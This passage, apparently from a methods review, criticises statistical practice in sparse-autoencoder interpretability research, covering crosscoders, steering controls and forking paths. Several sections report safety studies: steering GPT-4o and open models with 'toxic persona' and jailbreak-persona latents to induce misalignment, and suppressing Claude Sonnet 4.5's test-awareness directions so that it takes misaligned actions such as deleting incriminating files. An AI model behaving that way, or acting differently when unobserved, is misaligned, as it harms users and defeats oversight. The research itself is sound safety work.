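A latent that doesn't respond to inserted words could still depend on a style of writing. For the context-dependent latents, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. It read texts on which a latent was highly active and proposed what the latent responds to. It then wrote two kinds of test text, five of each per round:

- *False positives*: texts without reasoning that fit the proposed pattern. These counted if the latent's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning texts.
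- *False negatives*: paraphrases that were meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording. These counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the latent as a genuine reasoning latent or not.

Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 latents per configuration, 248 in the main experiments and 126 in the others. Gemini classified none of them as genuine. One latent in Gemma 3 4B was active on a calculation written out in separate steps. It was also active on instructions for packing china, with plates wrapped "separately" and cups cushioned "individually", but not on a paraphrase of the calculation that left out such words.

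A detector can be useful without being perfect, so rejecting a latent over a single counterexample would be harsh. With up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, even a latent that wrongly activated on only 10% of the non-reasoning texts would produce three false positives about 89% of the time. But where Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% of the latents failed within the first two, which allow ten attempts at each kind. At least three of those ten attempts must have succeeded for each kind, so these latents' errors were not rare.

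Some of the counterexamples are debatable. In one reasoning text, Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, and the writer works out that the problem calls for subtraction. The paraphrase keeps the facts, but it states that the problem requires basic arithmetic and describes the solution, so the writer is no longer deciding what to do. Another paraphrase replaces someone's thoughts about how to answer a question with a list of uses for machine learning in healthcare. A latent for planning could reasonably be inactive on both paraphrases. Conversely, the china instructions contain a plan, which some people would call reasoning.

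These examples show that the result depends on how strictly one defines reasoning. They support the narrower conclusion that the latents respond to a way of narrating a plan. A researcher could check whether the test is too strict for any latent to pass by running it on a latent whose meaning is already well established.

### Cues that are part of reasoning

The word "wait" may influence a model's reasoning as well as accompany it, because a language model generates text one token at a time and reads what it has already written. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that such words mark moments of reasoning inside the model, and its search statistic, ReasonScore, selects latents that are active at those moments. Ma and colleagues tested the same group's dictionary for a DeepSeek reasoning model, ranking candidate latents by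 Cohen's $d$, and again found none that met their requirements.

Two other studies support the idea that these words have a function. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that "wait" often appears near a sudden jump in the probability the model assigns to its answer. The word usually introduces a reconsideration before the jump, as in "Wait, but actually", and tends to introduce a check of the answer after it. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identifies latents that make the model more or less likely to write the word. Changing their activations led to different patterns of reasoning, such as starting again, recalling facts or double-checking.

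Neither study contradicts Ma and colleagues, because token injection measures what text activates a latent, not how the latent affects later text. A latent active before "wait" could help cause the model to reconsider. A latent active on the word itself, even in "Please wait by the entrance", is a word detector, although it may still contribute to the model's reasoning. Ma and colleagues say that they don't treat language and reasoning as opposites, and their results don't rule out a latent that responds to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning.

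The cue and the behaviour can be hard to separate even with interventions. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed latents it had linked to reasoning and found that the model also became much worse at producing formally structured output. The paper suggests that the latents encode both reasoning and formatting. If so, calling them either "reasoning latents" or "formatting latents" would be misleading.

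### Dictionaries that might contain a reasoning latent

When researchers fail to find a reasoning latent, the result applies only to the dictionaries they searched. Ma and colleagues searched dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents per layer, far fewer than the millions in the largest dictionaries. These dictionaries also encode one token at a time, whereas reasoning develops over whole passages. Even with the right dictionary, a 64-token excerpt may be too short to contain a complete inference. Information about reasoning could also be spread over many latents, and tests of single latents would miss it.

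Wang, Yang and colleagues tested a different kind of dictionary, the *Mean-Chunk* SAE, which averages the model's activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and learns to reconstruct the average. They trained it on Qwen3.5-9B-Base with the same text and dictionary size as two token-level SAEs. After they removed the cue words, the Mean-Chunk SAE still detected 66% of the backtracking texts, while each token-level SAE detected less than 5%.

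This is strong evidence that the token-level SAEs relied on the cue words, which agrees with Ma and colleagues. It also shows that not every sparse dictionary has this problem. But backtracking is narrower than reasoning, and a detector must also ignore texts that merely contain "wait". *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) reports similar evidence. For most properties of a reasoning step, token-level latents predicted no better than simple statistical baselines. An SAE that encodes whole steps predicted whether a step was correct or logical at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the more common answer.

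### Differences created by the training penalty

The misleading associations in the examples so far come from the text, but the way researchers train a dictionary can also create systematic false discoveries, even when the text is well chosen. A clear case comes from *model diffing*, the study of how further training changes a model. Developers usually train a *base model* to predict text and then *fine-tune* it, for example to become a chat assistant. Researchers want to know which concepts the chat model gained.

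In 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced the *crosscoder* for this purpose. It is a dictionary for two models at once. Each latent has one activation, computed from both models, but a separate direction for each. If its direction in the base model has a length near zero, the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model, and it appears to be unique to the chat model. The usual measure is

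$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}$ and $\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}$ are the latent's two directions. A value of 0.5 means equal lengths, and researchers call a latent *chat-only* if the value is at least 0.9.

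*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this measure can be badly wrong. The original crosscoder keeps its activations sparse with an *L1 penalty*. For each latent, the penalty is proportional to the latent's activation times the sum of the two lengths. This penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways.

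*Complete shrinkage* happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. A small base direction may add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so training reduces its length to zero. The same effect removes small components in Ma and colleagues' theorem. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

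*Latent decoupling* happens when a crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. Suppose the concept has an activation of $\alpha$ and a direction of length 1 in each model. A single shared latent has a sparsity penalty of $\alpha(1+1) = 2\alpha$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same activation have a combined penalty of $\alpha(1+0) + \alpha(0+1) = 2\alpha$ and give the same reconstruction. The training loss therefore does not favour the shared latent, and a researcher who finds the chat-only one may wrongly conclude that fine-tuning created the concept.

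In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts, so some of these pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept the base model already had.

### Checking whether a latent is really unique to one model

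To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*. They take a chat-only latent's activation $f(x_i)$ on each text and its chat direction, and find the multiple $\beta$ that best fits the base model's activations $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

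They calculate $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and take the ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both. To find the cause of a high ratio, they repeat the calculation separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it fails to reconstruct. A high ratio in the reconstructed part indicates latent decoupling, and a high ratio in the other part indicates complete shrinkage.

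They fix this by replacing the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the largest latent activations in each batch of training data. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of a direction, so there is less pressure to shrink a useful one to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept, because two latents would take up two of the limited places when one would be enough.

The table shows how many latents appeared unique to the fine-tuned model and how many of those were false according to latent scaling (a ratio above 0.6).

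| Fine-tuned model | L1 penalty: false / total | BatchTopK: false / total |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 / 3,176 (67%) | 1 / 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 / 2,442 (50%) | 13 / 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 / 1,844 (58%) | 2 / 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 / 59 (98%) | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 235 / 246 (96%) | 0 / 0 |

The error in the L1 results is in the directions that the crosscoder learned, so more prompts would not have corrected it. Retraining with a new seed would not have corrected it either, because the penalty would be the same. Minder and colleagues found signs of the same problem in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained independently.

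Minder and colleagues checked whether BatchTopK's low totals meant that it was missing real differences. For the Gemma chat model, they compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest $\Delta$. Both scaling ratios were below 0.4 for 979 of the BatchTopK latents and 201 of the L1 latents. BatchTopK had found more concepts that were largely specific to the chat model, but most of them fell below the 0.9 cut-off. In the reasoning and medical models it found no latents above the cut-off, so those two rows don't show that its discoveries are reliable there.

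Many of the BatchTopK latents also had clear meanings. One was active when a user stated something false, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request. But a crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or only changed when an existing one is active. The study covers only the middle layers of fairly small models.

Later designs try to capture differences more directly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), designed for narrow fine-tuning, reserves part of the dictionary for concepts that the two models don't share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) assigns some latents to each model in advance and fixes their direction in the other model at zero. This removes the pressure for those latents to become shared. But a length of zero is no longer evidence that a concept is unique to one model, because the researcher set it in advance. A concept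 present in both models could still end up in a reserved latent, so a test such as latent scaling is still necessary.

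## Steering and ablation as tests of selected latents

A latent can accompany a behaviour without influencing it. For example, removing Moghadasi and Ghaderi's latent for "the keys" did not improve GPT-2's answers. Because the researcher changes only the latent, an intervention like this can test for influence in a way that a correlation can't. But researchers often intervene on many latents, at several strengths, and report the ones that work, which brings back the multiple-comparisons problem at a later stage of the search.

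### Why correlations don't determine the effect of an intervention

Guo and colleagues asked whether the statistics used to find latents also predict the effects of changing those latents. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A search statistic selected 39 latents for this kind of question. Removing the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the first edit was four times as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the mismatch between rank and effect but doesn't show how common it is.

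Their argument starts from the effect of a small change. Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt and $F(H)$ the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. In steering, the edit is the same multiple of the latent's direction on every prompt. In ablation, it is minus the latent's activation times its direction, so it varies between prompts. The effect of a small edit is approximately the edit multiplied by the gradient $\nabla F$, which measures how quickly the output changes as each activation changes. The average over prompts is

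$$\alpha(\Delta) = E\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

This is the attribution of the intervention, the same kind of quantity that Templeton and colleagues used to rank latents.

Correlations don't determine $\alpha$ because the prompts reveal $F$ only at the activations they happen to produce. Take two prompts with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a direction $v$ perpendicular to the difference between them. Now consider the functions

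$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero on both prompts, so every $F_t$ gives the same outputs as $F$ on them. But the effect of steering along $v$ depends on $t$, which can be any positive or negative number. A statistic calculated from the two prompts therefore can't determine even the sign of the effect.

Using more prompts leaves fewer directions unexplored, but Guo and colleagues' small groups of comparable prompts covered very little of a space with 768 to 4,096 dimensions per token. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the directions in which the prompts varied. A large and varied dataset could cover the whole space, and then this particular argument would no longer apply.

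Even then, a prediction based on correlations can be wrong. Suppose a researcher fits a *linear probe*, in this case a regression of the output on how far the activations point in the latent's direction. The slope implies that an intervention will change the output by $\rho(\Delta)$. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

where each term is a separate source of error:

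- *Curvature* ($s$): if an activation is always $-1$ or $1$ and the output is its cube, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both.
- *Omitted variables* ($c$): if two activations are always equal and the output is simply the second one, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, but changing the first has no effect.
- *Varying sensitivity* ($e$): an ablation makes a larger edit on prompts where the latent is more active, and the output may be more or less sensitive on those prompts.

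The omitted variable is a confound in its most familiar form. The other two errors can occur even when no confound is present.

### Gradients, probes and actual effects

Guo and colleagues measured these errors in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. They chose latents on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. For a typical latent, the attribution of steering was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope. For latents chosen for their large slopes, the slope was typically about 130 to 400 times the actual effect of a small steering step.

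They also removed latents one at a time and compared the results with both predictions. Gradients predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for probes. The probes scored below 50% because they read only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted zero change for any latent that was inactive there, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The correlation between predicted and actual effects is a fairer comparison, and it also favours gradients, at 0.57 to 0.97 against $-0.05$ to 0.42 for probes. Probes that averaged over all the tokens rarely missed a latent entirely, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases.

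One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for every latent in a layer, so a researcher can rank a whole dictionary by attribution. The winner's curse applies to attribution as to any other search statistic. To address this, Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and removed them on others. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope.

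Sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by difference in means in 24 of the 28 combinations, but this advantage was not significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five alternatives tested. The comparison also favors large effects, which attribution selects for, and a large effect on an answer is not always the effect the researcher wants.

Gradients also describe only small changes. Suppose an activation is equally often 0 or 2, and the output is a quarter of its square. Setting the activation to zero lowers the average output by 0.5, as a probe would predict, but the attribution is $-1$. In the steering experiments, attribution identified the latent with the largest response in all 28 combinations of model and task when the step was small. It did so in 16 when the step equaled the latent's maximum activation, and in 5 when the step was five times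 that size. Random guessing would be right in about 3. Researchers who steer strongly therefore have to measure the effects by running the interventions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues wanted to know which latents make GPT-4o malicious after training on bad advice. They used 44 prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. A language model graded the answers, counting those that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts as misaligned. They then narrowed the dictionary in four steps:

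1. Rank all 2.1 million latents by how much their activation increased in nine misaligned versions of GPT-4o, and keep 1,000.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength, and keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
3. Steer with each of the 40 at 15 strengths, and use the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Keep the ten latents that control misalignment most strongly.

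All four steps used the same 44 prompts. The third step's rule for choosing a steering strength depends on coherence, so it is less likely to pick a lucky result than a rule that picks the strength with the most misaligned answers.

The second step is the most exposed to chance. Suppose that steering with any latent makes 2% of answers misaligned, and that the model answers each prompt once. The average latent would produce about one misaligned answer in its 44 answers. The best of 1,000 latents would typically produce five, or 11%, even though it is no different from the others. Compared with the unsteered model, it would seem to control misalignment. Retesting the 40 selected latents at new steering strengths removes some of this luck, but not the part that comes from the choice of prompts.

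The case for the ten latents therefore depends on evidence that wasn't used to choose them. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the latents' directions from the misaligned models' activations, the models became less misaligned. Chance variation in the original GPT-4o's answers could not produce this result. But the paper's outline of the method lists suppressing misalignment as a selection criterion, while its detailed description of the filtering mentions only adding the directions. If suppression influenced the selection, it isn't an independent check. The subtraction test also used the same prompts as the selection.

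Wang and colleagues also ranked the latents on different text, taking 100 examples from each of nine training datasets and again measuring which latents had become more active. The "toxic persona" latent came 58th out of 2.1 million, and three latents for sarcasm came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An unrelated latent would have about a 1 in 21,000 chance of reaching the top 100, or 1 in 200 if only 20,000 latents were ever active on such text. Four more of the ten were in the top 1,000, but the latents for conflict in fiction and first-person narrative were not. For the four latents in the top 100, this second ranking rules out a quirk of the 44 prompts as the explanation, though it used the same fine-tuned models and measured only activation.

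The best independent evidence of an effect is for the toxic persona latent. Steering the original GPT-4o with it made the model better at predicting the text of every dataset of incorrect advice, and worse on almost all the datasets of correct advice. This test used new text and did not rely on a grader's judgement. On a broader set of prompts, steering with the same latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors.

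Wang and colleagues also checked what this latent responds to, using 15,000 *jailbreak* prompts, which try to get around a model's restrictions, and 15,000 ordinary ones. Some of the jailbreaks ask the model to adopt a rule-breaking persona. The latent's highest activation distinguished these from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. This supports the label but doesn't show that the latent affects behaviour. The overall evidence is strong for the toxic persona latent but considerably weaker for some of the other nine.

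### Repeating the search on open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar search on Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained one version of each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field. Comparing the two versions filters out latents that respond only to the field. They ranked latents by the difference in activation between the versions on the same 44 prompts, took the top 200 for each field, and chose 126 latents across the four models by reading the labels.

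Steering with 25 of the 126 latents produced misaligned but coherent answers. The strongest was a latent for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3, which made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. Other researchers, who selected candidates differently, had found three of the four successful Llama latents in an earlier search of the same dictionary.

Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 latents per model, drawn at random from the same top-200 lists. For each latent, they recorded the highest misalignment rate across the steering strengths that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They report the averages of these rates.

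| Model | Latents chosen by label | Random latents from the same lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

A permutation test that shuffled latents within each model gave a p-value below 0.001. Since both groups came from the same ranking, the difference must come from the researchers' reading of the labels. A latent's position in the ranking did not correlate with its steering effect, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' conclusion that activation poorly predicts the effect of an intervention. The increase in activation seems more useful for shortening the list than for identifying the latents that matter most.

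Vetter and colleagues tried more strengths for promising latents than for random ones. They also kept the strength with the highest misalignment rate, which favours lucky results. But misaligned answers were so rare with random latents that a few extra attempts could hardly explain the gap. They scored each model on 240 answers, so one misaligned answer is a rate of 0.42%. The random latents averaged 0.06%, which means that only about one in seven produced even one misaligned answer.

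The latents that caused the most misalignment when added in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably suppress it when subtracted from the misaligned models. Adding and subtracting a direction therefore test different claims, so each test needs its own correction for multiple comparisons and its own controls.

### Fourteen chosen directions and ten random ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports a smaller comparison. Researchers picked 14 directions that might represent the idea of being in a test or a fictional scenario. Ten were SAE latents, and the other four were differences between the model's activations on pairs of contrasting sentences. They subtracted each direction while the model worked through 100 scenarios that tempt it to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files.

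Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios. Subtracting some of the chosen directions raised the rate to as much as 8–9%, though most rates were zero or between 1% and 5%. The researchers also subtracted ten random latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen latents, and saw no misaligned actions. They present this as evidence against the idea that any strong enough disturbance makes the model misbehave.

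The largest effect is probably not due to luck in the choice of scenarios. If steering made no difference on average, a change in the model's behaviour would be equally likely in either direction, and the chance of nine changes all being for the worse would be 1 in 512. A Bonferroni correction for 14 directions gives a p-value of about 0.03. With eight changes, all for the worse, it would be about 0.05.

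Whether the effect comes from what the direction represents is a separate question, and here the sample size is the number of directions. Testing more scenarios would measure each direction more precisely, but there would still be only ten random ones. If the researchers had named a single direction in advance and it had beaten all ten, the smallest possible p-value would be

$$\frac{1}{10+1} \approx 0.09$$

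In fact, they tested 14 chosen directions. If all 24 directions were interchangeable, the one with the largest effect would be among those 14 with probability $14/24 \approx 0.58$. The maximum of 8–9% is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Several non-zero effects are much more convincing. If $k$ of the 24 directions have any effect and the directions are interchangeable, the probability that all $k$ are among the chosen ones is

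$$P = \binom{14}{k}\Big/\binom{24}{k}$$

The table gives this probability and the equivalent for a closer comparison, between the ten chosen latents and the ten random latents.

| Directions with a non-zero effect | All among 14 chosen, none among 10 random | All among 10 chosen latents, none among 10 random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 24% |
| 3 | 18% | 11% |
| 4 | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 2% |
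| 6 | 2% | 0.5% |

Five non-zero effects among the 14 directions, or four among the ten latents, would be enough for a p-value below 0.05. The comparison using only the latents needs fewer because its two groups are the same size. It is also fairer, because the researchers did not scale the four sentence-based directions to the same length as the latents, and a difference in length could explain a difference in effect.

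These probabilities assume that the researchers treated every direction alike, but the tuning raises some doubt about that. The card says they set the steering strengths ad hoc, "aiming to maximize observable effects" without making the model incoherent. All the SAE latents in an experiment, including the random ones, shared one strength. But if the researchers settled on that strength by watching the chosen directions, it may suit those directions better. Trying several strengths also makes a direction more likely to come first by chance. If a single direction were compared with ten controls at five strengths, with independent results, it would have a 38% chance of coming first at least once. Results at neighbouring strengths are similar, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

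Follow-up experiments used the same list of directions, so they involved no new search. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, subtracting the directions led to one or a few misaligned actions, compared with none before. There were still none in scenarios about financial crime. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the strongest effects were significantly larger than those of random latents, although the researchers had changed the steering strength. Anthropic concludes that the effect depends heavily on the type of scenario. A simpler confirmation would test only the strongest direction from the first experiment, once, at a fixed strength, against new random latents on new scenarios.

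### What a sound set of control latents needs

Researchers can steer or ablate random latents to measure how much the behaviour changes when they disturb the model in a way that should be irrelevant. This comparison works only if intervening on the random latents disturbs the model about as much as intervening on the chosen ones. Random networks play a similar role for searches, because they show what a search finds in a network that has learned nothing.

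For steering, the vectors added for the selected and control latents should have the same length. For ablation, the size of the edit depends on how often and how strongly a latent is active, so the controls should match the selected latents on both. Otherwise the controls can be far too easy to beat. Ablating a dead latent changes nothing, and ten latents drawn at random from Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would include six or seven dead ones on average.

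Activation frequency can also matter for steering, because the directions of a common latent and a rare one may have very different roles in the model. Vetter and colleagues' controls are reasonably close in frequency, since they became more active after the same training. The Sonnet 4.5 card mentions matching the lengths but doesn't mention matching activation frequencies. Directions that don't come from an SAE need controls of the same kind, such as differences between activations on pairs of unrelated sentences.

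Each control should also get the same tuning as the chosen latent. If a researcher tries 15 steering strengths for that latent and reports the best result, they should compare it with the best of 15 for each control. Alternatively, they can choose strengths on separate prompts, or use a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome of interest, such as Wang and colleagues' limit on incoherence.

For one direction chosen in advance, 19 controls are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold requires 279 controls for 14 directions and 19,999 for 1,000 directions. Comparing whole groups, as Vetter and colleagues did, requires far fewer controls but shows only that the chosen latents are more effective on average.

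A small set of controls can also miss a common side effect. If subtracting 26% of all latents caused misaligned actions, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no misaligned actions with ten random latents. We would then expect about four of the 14 chosen directions to have an effect for reasons unrelated to their meaning. If 59 controls showed no effect, the same reasoning would limit the share of latents with this side effect to about 5%.

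Testing the selected latents on new prompts removes the luck in their measured effects, but it does not replace random controls. Suppose steering with 1% of latents makes a model misbehave by disrupting its safety training, whatever those latents represent. A search of 1,000 latents by steering effect would find about ten of these, and they would work on new prompts too. To rule this out, the controls have to go through the same selection process. For Wang and colleagues' search, that would mean taking 1,000 latents with similar activation frequencies that did not become more active after the training on bad advice, and narrowing them to ten in the same way. The first round of steering would require 44,000 more answers at one per prompt. If the ten controls were just as effective, the original latents' effects would still be real but could no longer show that the training had worked through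 those latents in particular.

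## Analyst choices in open-ended and targeted investigations

A correction for multiple comparisons accounts for the latents a researcher tested, but not for the other analyses the researcher might have run. Before scoring the latents, the researcher also chooses the prompts, the layer, the dictionary and a way to summarize activations across tokens. When the data influence these choices, they add comparisons that the correction does not include.

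### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this can happen even if a researcher runs only one test. They distinguish four procedures:

1. Run the one test that the question allows.
2. Choose one of several possible tests before seeing the data, and run it.
3. Look at the data, choose the test that seems appropriate, and run only that one. With different data, the choice would have been different.
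4. Run many tests and report the best result.

Critics often seem to accuse researchers of the fourth procedure, and the researchers can truthfully reply that they ran a single test. Gelman and Loken think most of these researchers follow the third procedure. They call the set of analyses that other data would have led to a garden of forking paths.

One of their examples is a psychology study that reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers combined the two colours, but a difference in pink alone would also have fitted their theory. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared those days with all others. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each choice looks reasonable by itself, and researchers can make such choices without deliberately searching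 for a result.

A p-value depends on the data that chance could have produced, as well as the data observed. If researchers would have analyzed other data differently, the calculation has to account for that. It is therefore fair to criticize them for what they would have done with data they never saw.

Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, gives an example with three such choices, which lead to eight possible tests. Rubin puts the resulting false-positive rate at 33.66% instead of 5%. This is $1 - 0.95^8$, the probability that at least one of eight independent tests is significant. It is the right figure for a researcher whose choices always lead to a significant test if there is one. In general, the rate is

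$$P(\text{false positive}) = \sum_{\text{paths}} P(\text{path})\,P(\text{significant} \mid \text{path})$$

If the choice of path is unrelated to the result, every term on the right has a 5% error rate, and so does the whole procedure. Choosing a layer because the SAE reconstructs it accurately therefore does little harm. The error rate can rise above 5% if the analyst instead chooses the layer because one of its latents separates the prompts best.

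### The choices in a study of latents

A study of latents involves at least nine choices of this kind.

| Choice | Some reasonable options |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Written by hand, generated by a model or taken from a dataset, with or without ambiguous cases |
| Layer | A middle layer, the layer where a classifier works best, or every layer |
| Dictionary | Small or large, with one of several SAE designs |
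| Summary over tokens | Maximum, average or last token |
| Search statistic | Difference in means, correlation or attribution |
| Threshold | A fixed number of latents, a corrected p-value or a minimum effect size |
| Label | Broad or narrow, written by a person or a language model |
| Steering strength | The same for every latent, or tuned for each one |
| Stopping point | After a planned number of prompts, or once the result looks clear |

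Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a latent for deception is more active when a model lies. Three layers, two dictionaries, three ways of summarizing tokens and two statistics give $3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 36$ defensible analyses. If there is no real association and the analyses are independent, the probability that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is

$$1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 0.84$$

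Analyses of the same prompts are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. For one-sided tests, the probability is about 42% if every pair of z-scores has a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about 22%, still more than four times the nominal rate.

Gelman and Loken add that this would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and little noise. A p-value of one in a billion is still tiny when multiplied by 36. Uncounted analyses mainly threaten borderline results. With a very strong result, the greater risk is that the researcher's choices changed what was being measured.

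### Where each style of investigation is exposed

In an open-ended search, the researcher knows the number of latents and can correct for it. This correction is already so strict that a few extra analyses make little difference. For a million latents, the Bonferroni threshold is a z-score of about 5.3, and also correcting for 36 ways of running the search raises it to about 5.9. Detecting the same association with 80% power then takes about 20% more prompts.

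Before correction, a targeted test of one latent has a much more lenient threshold than an open-ended search, a z-score of about 1.6. Correcting for 36 analyses raises the threshold to about 3.0, so the test needs 2.4 times as many prompts. Researchers rarely make this correction, because a paper about one concept and one latent appears to contain only one test.

The weakness of an open-ended search is that the researcher writes the hypothesis after seeing the result. Correcting for multiple comparisons can support the claim that a latent is associated with the prompts marked as deceptive, but not the further claim that it is a "deception latent". If the top latent had responded to secrets, sarcasm or villains in fiction, the researcher could have called that an aspect of deception too. The label is therefore a new hypothesis, and the researcher needs to test it on prompts that were not used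 in the search.

In a targeted investigation, the researcher chooses the concept first but can still choose which latent represents it. If three latents have labels about deception, the 36 analyses become 108, and the chance of at least one significant result rises to 99.6%, assuming the analyses are independent. A researcher might keep the latent that behaves as expected and dismiss the other two as badly labelled. That may be correct, but the choice was based on the results.

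The researcher can also change what counts as success after seeing the result. They can say that the latent represents lying if it is active when the model lies, or that it represents the concept of a lie if it is active only on stories about liars. To rule this out, the researcher has to fix both the latent and the required behaviour before the test, as Ma and colleagues did with their three requirements for a reasoning latent. Identifying the latent by its number, or by a rule applied to separate texts, leaves less room for choice than identifying it by its label.

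### How much the settings change the results

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far the scores for latents' labels depend on the way researchers calculate them. They varied the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the label and the wording of the label. They also compared three kinds of SAE. The experiments covered two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scores. Two of the scores were detection and fuzzing. The third, *simulation*, is the correlation between a latent's activations and those that a language model predicts from the label. The fourth, *purity*, measures how far the latent's high activations are limited to the labelled concept.

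For every score on both models, the four settings together accounted for more variation than the kind of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the kind of SAE for less than 7%. The kind of SAE had its largest share, 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the collection of text accounted for 50%.

The table shows how consistent individual latents' scores on Pythia were when one setting changed. The measure is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means perfect consistency, and a value near 0 means that a latent's first score is almost useless for predicting its second.

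| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Some inconsistency between collections of text is legitimate, because a latent for programming may have little to respond to in Wikipedia. But the random draw should not matter. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. With 250 latents, the expected overlap is 0.4 latents.

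Average scores were much steadier. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections of text. The results therefore cast more doubt on the selection of individual latents than on comparisons between whole dictionaries. But the differences between kinds of SAE were mostly small, and their direction depended on which score was used, so a small gap between two papers could come from their settings.

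The main comparison also compares four sources of variation with one, and it includes only three kinds of SAE. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scoring model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 latents per condition, and they call their variance estimates approximate.

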